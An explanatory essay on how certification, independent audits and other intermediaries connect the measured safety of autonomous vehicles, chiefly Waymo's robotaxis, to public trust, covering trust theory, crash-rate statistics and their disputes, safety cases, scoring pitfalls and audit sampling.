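# How certification and independent audits connect the measured trustworthiness of autonomous systems to people's trust

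## Trust, trustworthiness and the intermediary between them

Certification and independent auditing serve people who must rely on a product they cannot examine themselves. A specialist checks the product, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a verdict that everyone else relies on. This old arrangement has a new use with autonomous systems, meaning robots, vehicles and programs that operate without human control, because the systems' behaviour is hard for outsiders to judge and their mistakes can kill.

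Driverless taxis are the most familiar case. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

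These taxis differ from private cars with driver assistance. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and up to level 2 a human must watch the road at all times. A taxi with nobody at the wheel is level 4. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, must operate without a human ready to take over, but only within set limits such as a mapped district or certain weather.

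Suppose a woman is deciding whether to ride in a driverless car. She would like to know how often such cars injure people, compared with human drivers on the same streets. She would also like to know whether the sensors can detect a cyclist in heavy rain, what the car does when a computer fails, and whether last week's software update changed any of this. She can't learn these things by looking at the car, or even by riding in it, because serious crashes are so rare that she should expect a smooth trip from a mediocre system as well as a good one. As Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, hardly anyone has the expertise or tools to assess complex digital systems, and even experts often lack access to the detailed information they would need.

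### Trust and trustworthiness

In a self-driving car, trust is a state of the passenger, while trustworthiness is a property of the car or the company that runs it. People blur the two in everyday speech, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from treating one as a substitute for the other.

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a paper about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction but won't trust him with bad news.

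In their model, a person forms trust from three judgements about the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain; a colleague you trust with analysis may be bad at dealing with an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that they hold to principles you find acceptable. A low rating on any one of the three can undermine trust. People also differ in their propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

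According to Mayer and colleagues, a person acts on her willingness to trust only if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. A passenger may therefore ride across town alone in an autonomous car but refuse to ride in it with a small child, even though her opinion of the car is the same. After the ride, she raises or lowers her estimate of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity depending on how it went.

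Ridership is therefore a poor measure of trust. Devitt (2018) notes in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that people already rely on systems they distrust, as when they accept an app's unreasonable privacy policy because they want the service. Some of those 51,000 daily passengers may have ridden without trusting the system because they wanted to get home.

Mayer and colleagues built their model for one person trusting another inside an organisation, and they warned that it might not apply in other settings. It fits a car poorly, because a car has no goodwill or principles. In *Trust in automation*, a research review published in *Human Factors* in 2004, Lee and See adapted the model's three judgements to machines. Performance replaces ability and concerns what the automation does and how reliably. Process replaces integrity and concerns how the automation works and whether its algorithms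 suit the situation. Purpose replaces benevolence and concerns why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. Lee and See argue that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

Devitt goes further, suggesting that integrity may properly belong to the engineers, designers and company representatives. If those people report honestly to experts such as regulators, the machine need not convey anything about integrity to its users. That seems right for the taxi, because the passenger's doubts about honesty and motive are doubts about Waymo, and examining only the vehicle would not resolve them. Devitt also cites research in which a single lapse of integrity could destroy trust in a way that a single incompetent act did not.

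Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system has the properties that would justify relying on it, regardless of what anyone believes about it. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical vocabulary from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it more narrowly as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The vocabulary gives fifteen characteristics as examples, including safety, security, reliability, privacy, transparency and accountability. Which ones apply depends on the context. Integrity is also listed, in the sense of accurate, complete and unaltered data rather than honesty. The definition can apply to organisations as well as products.

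Because the ISO/IEC definition includes the words "in a verifiable way", a very safe car fails it if the maker has kept no evidence of that safety. It is clearer to treat safety and evidence of safety separately, since a passenger in that car would be safe but would have no good reason to think so.

### Calibrated trust

People can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. They describe pilots who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse. Some paper-mill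 operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Undertrust can also lead to injury, for example if a passenger turns down a driverless taxi for a more dangerous human driver.

Calibration can be described more finely in terms of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust varies with differences in capability. If one company's taxis crashed five times as often as another's and the public trusted both about equally, resolution would be poor, even if the average level of trust were about right. Specificity is how closely trust matches the capability of particular parts of a system at particular times. A passenger with specific trust relies on the car on dry streets but hesitates in fog, or reconsiders after a major software update. Safety reports can be judged by how well they support both, and a bare pass or fail supports very little resolution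 and almost no specificity.

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model, summarised in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), describes how people's trust can come to match the facts. A system has some actual trustworthiness and gives off cues to it, such as information about its accuracy. The user detects and uses these cues to form a judgement, called perceived trustworthiness, which may diverge from actual trustworthiness at every step. Some cues also carry little information. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of university chatbots, notes that interface design can strongly influence users while revealing little about the quality of the system, as a clean cabin and a calm recorded voice would in a taxi.

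The company that sells rides in an autonomous vehicle also designs the cues that passengers use to judge whether to trust it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, observes that providers are unlikely to build systems that reveal their own mediocrity. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers should test their own models but cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves, so the evaluation has to come from an institution with no conflict of interest with the industry.

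Third-party reports can change people's behaviour whether or not the reports are true. Lee and See describe research in which people responded more slowly to warnings once false alarms had occurred. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this delay, although the alarms were no more reliable than before. An intermediary can therefore damage the calibration of trust as easily as improve it.

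### From measurements to a decision

Fettweis and colleagues, mostly communications engineers in Dresden, combine these pieces into a single model. They were concerned with the next generation of mobile networks, through which robots and vehicles will exchange data. They start from the theory of Mayer and colleagues, which is about perceptions, and add objective measurement as an earlier step.

Engineers first measure each of the system's trustworthiness characteristics, such as reliability, safety and confidentiality, as far as they can. Availability is fairly easy to measure, but privacy and benevolence have no generally accepted measure. Combining the results into one score is also a problem.

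Next, the person filters and weights the measurements. One passenger cares mainly about crash rates and another about cameras in the cabin. The weights are shaped by her memory of earlier experiences and her current state, including her mood, both of which are unrelated to the car's present condition. She then decides whether to trust the car, and how far. What happens afterwards goes into her memory and changes the weights she will apply next time. If the taxi brakes violently on Monday, she may give smoothness more weight on Tuesday, although no measurement of the car has changed.

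Fettweis and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements may have little influence on people's trust. People might choose a green car over a blue one because green inspires confidence in them, which lowers the risk they perceive but not the actual risk. They argue that designers and regulators must therefore not let individuals decide how much certain characteristics matter. If every car on offer meets a strict minimum standard of safety, people can choose by colour without facing unacceptable risk.

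The feedback loop has an important weakness for vehicles. Passengers quickly learn from experience about things that happen on every trip, such as comfort and punctuality. But a fatal crash may happen only once in many millions of miles, so almost no passengers learn about that risk from experience, and the few who do learn too late. Riding in a vehicle therefore cannot give a passenger calibrated trust in its safety, the characteristic she cares about most.

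In the extended version of the model, people who are unable or unwilling to measure the characteristics and compare them with their own expectations delegate the job to third parties, who carry out reviews, certification or audits. Fettweis and colleagues call these third parties mediators; this section calls them intermediaries. Earlier passengers can also act as intermediaries by sharing their judgements as ratings, and a system's reputation is the sum of such reports.

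When a passenger relies on an intermediary to assess an autonomous system, calibrated trust depends on two links. The intermediary's verdict has to track how trustworthy the system is, and the passenger's trust has to track the verdict. A false pass, which is a favourable verdict on a system that does not deserve it, misleads the people who follow verdicts most closely.

### The kinds of intermediary

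The terms for intermediaries' work have fairly exact meanings, but newspapers and company brochures often use them interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, classifies checks by the checker's interest in the product. The provider, or an outside consultant acting on its behalf and under its control, carries out first-party checks. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as do buyers, consumer organisations and regulators that enforce product law on the public's behalf. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. In ordinary usage, including that of Fettweis and colleagues, "third party" means any outsider.

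| Term | What it is | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | In ordinary use, a published judgement by a tester or user. In ISO/IEC's narrower sense, a check on whether the evidence is adequate before anyone decides | Anyone; in the narrow sense, whoever runs the assessment |
| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against criteria fixed in advance, ending in a report | First, second or third party |
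| Self-certification | The manufacturer's own declaration that its product meets the rules | First party |
| Certification | A formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements | Third party |
| Type approval | A decision, made before sale, that a vehicle type meets the rules | Government authority (a second party, going by ISO/IEC's examples) |
| Accreditation | A formal finding that a certifier or testing body is competent and impartial | Third party |

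Self-certification is not certification in ISO/IEC's sense, because nobody outside the company makes the statement. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treats impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as separate. An independent certifier might still be biased or have a conflict of interest. A certificate conveys assurance that the product met the requirements at issue, but it does not by itself give the passenger any legal guarantee.

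### The recursive problem

A passenger who relies on an intermediary to judge a car must still judge the intermediary. Fettweis and colleagues call this a recursive challenge, because how far it is rational to rely on a certificate depends on how trustworthy the certification body is. The three judgements that Mayer and colleagues described now apply to the certifier: whether its engineers are good enough to find the faults, whose interests it serves, and whether it would publish bad news about a large client. Accreditation partly addresses the problem, since an accreditor examines the certifier, but the passenger does not know the accreditor either.

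Judging the certifier instead of each product helps, because one certifier covers many products and builds a record over years, and people have more practice judging institutions than perception software. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about them individually. Lee and See also warn that this kind of trust is fragile, because it depends on the category a person belongs to and an abnormal event can undermine it.

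Fettweis and colleagues suggest regulating the mediators and letting capable outsiders check their work. Most people will never inspect a system themselves, but the few who are able to do so act as a safeguard against a mediator that misbehaves.

This places two demands on the design of the system itself. The first is auditability, the extent to which its records, documents and access arrangements let an outsider check claims about it. If a taxi keeps no log of what its sensors detected before a collision, even the best auditor can only guess what they detected. The second is support for reputation systems, so that the experience of past users reaches future ones. For a vehicle whose software changes every few weeks, that would presumably mean tying each rating to a software version, so that passengers don't rely on ratings of outdated software. Fettweis and colleagues class both as "meta-requirements",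 more abstract than any particular function. Both have to be met early because engineers cannot recover data that the car never stored.

The authors acknowledge that they did not test the model empirically. They offer examples from other people's work and from the market. In a study by Wiedemann and colleagues, customers saw mobile phones with higher radiation-absorption values as riskier and leaned towards phones with lower values, though a low value did not guarantee a purchase. Sales of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 fell after its battery problems in 2016, but Apple's iPhone 6 set sales records despite reports in 2014 that its casing bent.

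These cases support the intermediary's role better than they support the rest of the model. Fettweis and colleagues note that the overheating phones' objective characteristic had not changed; press reports had changed what buyers knew about it. But the model can explain any outcome, since the measured characteristic can account for a fall in sales and subjective weighting can account for steady sales. A test would have to establish how much weight people give each characteristic before they choose, then vary the system's measured safety and the published verdict separately to see which one their trust follows.

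## Measuring whether a driverless vehicle deserves trust

To estimate how often a driverless car kills people, an intermediary can start by counting deaths and miles driven. But deaths are so rare that the estimate is unreliable until the fleet has driven a very long way. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how many miles a fleet would need to drive.

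### The mileage problem

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. It may be safe, or it may have been lucky. If its true death rate is r per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). By convention, statisticians rule out a rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate therefore satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

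Kalra and Paddock put the American traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting r to that figure gives n = 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock used an equivalent formula, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death.

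If the fleet has one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the fleet needs roughly 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Estimating the fleet's death rate takes far longer than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would need even more miles because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

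Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that a vehicle injures people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough test miles before release to show the same for deaths. Waymo has since accumulated its miles mostly by running a taxi service, so the public has taken part in testing that was supposed to happen before release.

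### What Waymo's miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total had been 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in those six months.

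Waymo identifies its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It compares them with police crash records and mileage estimates for human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

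The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation for random events, which treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
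| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

If the benchmark is roughly right, chance cannot explain these differences. Figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its taxis had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and about one time in seven they would have none.

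Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a different method to check an earlier part of the record. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They started with 1,692 reports filed by all the companies between July 2021 and December 2024, then removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. One removed incident involved a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot.

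For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate in the same areas (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

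The researchers acknowledge that their judgement of each crash was subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against Waymo and didn't adjust for crashes that human drivers hide from the police. The study is independent of Waymo's crash analysis but relies on mileage figures that the company supplies voluntarily. Almost everything the public knows about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore work out how often those companies' cars crash.

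The results for some kinds of crash are less certain than the totals. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, which gave a ratio of 1.19 and an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or more than three times as dangerous. Waymo's newer count is nine crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected, a reduction of between 74% and 94%. That would show that Waymo is safer for cyclists than human drivers, but so far the comparison relies on Waymo's own benchmark.

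Rear-end collisions have improved least. Waymo's rate is 48% lower than the rate expected from human drivers, but other types of crash fell further, so rear-end collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type's share of all crashes falls only if its rate falls by more than the total. Waymo's cars are seldom the ones that run into the car ahead. Teoh and colleagues put their rate of doing so 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being struck from behind was 40% lower, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

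It is still unsettled whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, publishes no separate count, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it depends on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate on all American roads, whereas the data of Teoh and colleagues imply that drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

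City Journal, a policy magazine, described Waymo and New York's drivers as essentially tied on fatal crashes, but warned that the data were too sparse to conclude much. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its system avoided all of them when the system replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds that a computer driver might cause.

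### Disputes over the comparison

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Much of the argument is about which trips count as equivalent.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe", though they consider it a fair comparison with how people actually drive. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the streets as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Its internal tests use a stricter standard, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and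 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the latest cars.

A passenger in New York may care more about how Waymo compares with the taxi driver she would otherwise hire. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans published a safety analysis, since retracted, which reported that Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles, based on three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire vehicle crashes. They retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to a note now at the top of Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* Waymo says there is no public data on professional drivers that would allow the comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

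Even when a driverless vehicle is compared with ordinary drivers, the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

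Both methods are defensible. A rough test is to compare Waymo's injury rates with the lower benchmark, without any corrections in the company's favor. The reduction then shrinks to 58% in Phoenix, 47% in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles and 63% in Austin, although the periods do not match exactly. The claim that Waymo is safer than the average driver therefore depends less on the choice of benchmark than the claim that it is 82% safer.

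Comparing crash rates can also mislead if they use different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. Police figures often give the number of crashes, while a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crashed. Comparing the two rates without adjustment makes the company look nearly twice as bad as it is.

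Another objection is that Waymo's taxis drive many miles empty, with no occupant to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved empty cars, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

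Waymo's overall injury crash rate includes miles driven without passengers. It is a good measure for the city but less useful to a passenger, who wants to know the risk on the miles she rides. Waymo does not publish those miles separately. If half its miles were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half, a pessimistic assumption, the rate would double to about 1.35 per million miles, still well below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77.

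### Software, new cities and other harms

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and persistent critic of the industry's claims, objects to pooling data from years of driving by different software versions. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown so fast that the 20-year figure is out of date. But the estimate also assumed that no software update would introduce a new defect, and Waymo's pooled figures rely on the same assumption.

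At its recent pace, the fleet covers about 16 million miles in four weeks. If one software release ran on every car for that long without a death, then by the 3/n rule its death rate could still be as high as 19 per 100 million miles, some 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. Injuries are frequent enough to show a problem sooner. Waymo would expect about ten injury crashes over those miles, compared with 60 for human drivers, so a release that had lost most of that advantage would probably be noticeable within a month. Waymo says it pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics, and that it tests each release against acceptance criteria before using it.

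The published comparison also covers only five of Waymo's 14 cities, none of which gets much snow, and leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or to other companies. Passengers of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could not have learned the risks of its robotaxis from Waymo's record, for example. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her.

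Third-party tests can provide evidence about a system before it has a driving record. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found previously unknown dangerous situations. Such tests can expose a bad system quickly, but passing them would not establish that a system kills fewer people than human drivers do.

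Waymo excludes from its crash comparison any crash in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles either. If a taxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison misses the crash. In June 2025 Waymo also redesigned its public page to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its September release notes (Waymo, 2025). It still offers the figures on minor crashes as downloads. Severe crashes matter most, but the change also gave prominence to larger reductions. In the IIHS study, the reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries or deaths and 68% for all crashes.

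More traffic could cancel some of the benefit. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that experts think robotaxis would draw New Yorkers away from public transport, which it described as 95% safer than cars. Waymo replies that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes.

Waymo's arithmetic is off, and the kind of trip its taxis replace matters most. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before crashes increased. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken the subway goes from about a twentieth of a car's risk to about a fifth. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure risk differently, but a robotaxi that is safer than a human-driven car can still make that passenger's trip more dangerous.

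In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, who both formerly worked on safety at Lyft, describe rides that go wrong without a crash. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called emergency services about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out. Yarin and Anand accept that removing the driver also removes a danger, and that many women feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. But a driver would have noticed an unconscious passenger. The industry has no agreed way to classify or count such failures.

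Koopman objects most fundamentally to judging safety by averages. In an online comment, Koopman predicted that society would compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, and called the comparison with humans valid but the "net statistical approach" invalid. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* judges such a crash by how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk of the setting. Such a driver slows down near a school before any child appears, so the crash is not excused just because the car could not have stopped once the child appeared.

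Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, took the opposite view in Smart Cities Dive, urging people to rely on data from millions of miles instead of reacting to one viral video. Koopman is right that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving near a school. But Waymo has had 183 injury crashes, and anyone could pick a damning or a reassuring one. A regulator needs to look at individual incidents to find faults, and at rates to know how much harm those faults do.

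### The safety case

Engineers already have some confidence in a car's safety when it first drives on a public road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher criticised Kalra and Paddock's calculation for treating the miles driven as all that anyone knew about the car. He and his colleagues instead ask how much those miles add to the engineers' existing confidence. The answer depends heavily on how good the reasons for that confidence were, so an intermediary has to examine them.

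A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one, together with its internal release tests, to decide whether its cars are ready, and an outside firm has audited its safety case programme. Waymo's crash figures serve as a check, after deployment, on whether the earlier reasoning was sound, but the company says they can't establish that the cars are "safe enough".

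The basic parts are a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. Here is an invented fragment about the passenger's worry that a taxi might fail to detect a cyclist in heavy rain.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets with a 25 mph limit, in rain up to a stated intensity, the taxi detects a cyclist ahead in time to stop |
| Argument | With a half-second delay and gentle braking on a wet road, the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop, so detecting the cyclist at 40 metres leaves a margin |
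| Evidence | In 600 test runs in artificial rain, the taxi detected a dummy cyclist at 40 metres or more every time |
| Assumptions | Artificial rain affects the sensors as real rain does; the taxi runs the software version that the engineers tested |

An assessor can challenge each row. By the 3/n rule, 600 runs without a miss are consistent with a miss rate as high as 3/600, or 0.5%, which is far too high for a fleet that passes thousands of cyclists a day. The company would need more runs or another argument, perhaps that a second type of sensor catches what the first misses. The assessor might also ask whether the dummy wore dark clothing, or what the taxi does when the rain exceeds the stated limit. After a software update, the company has to repeat the tests or explain why the change could not have affected detection.

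Laying out the argument this way reveals the gap before anyone gets hurt. It also allows a more specific verdict than a crash rate does. For example, an assessor could accept the case for dry streets and reject it for heavy rain.

Two standards shape safety cases. One of them, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, covers assurance cases, a broader category that also includes cases about security or reliability. It requires a top-level claim, an argument that links this claim to the evidence through smaller claims, and a statement of the assumptions. It sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a badly reasoned case can still conform.

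*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600, a standard whose drafting Koopman led, as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. The standard lists hazards and topics that a company's safety case must address or justify leaving out, including sensor faults, maintenance and the behavior of other road users. It also calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular road test. Two companies can therefore both follow it and choose different levels of risk, so someone outside the company still has to judge whether the chosen level is acceptable.

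### Why one trustworthiness score misleads

A single score is easier to compare with a rival's than a long argument is, but even a score that combines only two qualities can hide the decision that matters. Chance and colleagues sorted the qualities they found in the literature into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics, and how easily a regulator can check the system.

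Suppose vehicle A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for security against hackers, while vehicle B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If safety counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.82 to 0.72. The two tie when safety counts for exactly 60%. The ranking therefore depends on the weights someone chooses as well as on the vehicles' scores. If a certifier published only the totals, a passenger could not tell how far her trust rested on the measurements and how far on that person's priorities.

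The scales are also partly arbitrary. Crash rates have natural units, but there is no obvious reason to score a set of security tests 0.5 rather than 0.6. In a weighted average, strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. But a car is unsafe if a hacker can take control of its brakes, however well it drives on its own, so A's 0.9 for safety depends partly on security that A lacks.

Floors, or minimum scores for each quality, solve part of this problem. A regulator might require at least 0.6 for security, which would exclude A whatever the weights. A floor of 0.8 for safety would exclude B. If the regulator imposed both, neither vehicle would qualify. That may well be the right result, but ranking the vehicles by their average scores would hide it, because one would always come out ahead. These floors are the strict minimum standards that Fettweis and colleagues called for. Someone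 still has to justify each floor, but people can debate them openly, one quality at a time.

Safety scores can also go out of date. A score describes the software that engineers tested and the streets where they tested it, so it may no longer apply after an update or a move to a snowy city. Even an unchanged car can become less secure as attackers discover new weaknesses. Chance and colleagues argue that systems whose functions change in use need some monitoring during operation, because design-stage tests cannot cover what the systems later become. A certifier should therefore publish the software version, operating area and test date with each score, and withdraw the score when any of the conditions it depends on no longer holds.

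## How an independent audit turns evidence into a verdict

A company writes its own safety case, so other people have little reason to believe it until an outsider has checked it. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months examining how Waymo manages its safety case and how Waymo's staff help its cars remotely. It found that both programmes met the requirements in the documents it checked them against. A passenger hears only that result, and how much it should reassure her depends on what the auditors examined and how much information the result leaves out.

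Two international standards describe the steps in detail. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, the rules and routines by which a company runs its work. A voluntary audit need not follow either standard, and Waymo does not describe TÜV SÜD's audits as certification under them, but the standards are still useful for judging how thorough an audit is.

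### From contract to certificate

The developer usually picks and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to describe where its money comes from and give general information about its fees (IAS, *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist*, 2021). But the public does not learn which other auditors the developer approached first.

The two sides then agree on criteria and scope, and the certifier must turn down work it lacks the competence to do. In the invented safety case, a taxi has to detect a cyclist in heavy rain. If the agreed scope is "procedures for managing the safety case", the auditors can do their job perfectly without asking whether 40 metres is a long enough detection distance. The announcement will probably mention what the scope included, but readers must work out for themselves what it left out.

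The client has to give the certifier access to documents, equipment, premises, staff and subcontractors, but assessors differ in how deeply they investigate. IET's *Assessment of safety related compliance claims (SRCC)*, guidance from a British engineering institution, covers how to scrutinize a safety claim as its author presents it, but not the evidence behind it. An assessor who did only that could confirm that the rain argument is coherent without opening the logs of the 600 test runs.

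Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they sample. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 detailed claims, 20 of them badly supported, and the auditors pick 50 at random. They would miss all 20 about one time in three (roughly 0.98⁵⁰). For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 140 claims. If only one claim is bad, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, and an error in a single claim about braking could lead to a death. A random sample is therefore decent evidence about the general quality of a company's work, but it can't do much to rule out a fatal mistake. If auditors know which claims are the most dangerous, they can improve the odds by concentrating on those.

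When auditors find a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), they must tell the client, who can correct it and ask them to evaluate that part again. For management systems, the ISO/IEC process also includes analysing the cause and checking that the correction worked. Finding and correcting faults is probably the main way an audit improves safety. But a company that began with forty faults and fixed them gets the same certificate as one that began with none, although it is more likely to fall short of the requirements again soon afterwards.

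Someone who took no part in the evaluation reviews the results, and that person or another outsider to the evaluation decides whether to certify the product. This guards against auditors who have grown friendly with the client. It also means that the person deciding knows the product mainly through a file, and doesn't learn of any doubts the evaluators left out of it. The certificate gives a scope, a date and sometimes an expiry date, but not how close the decision was.

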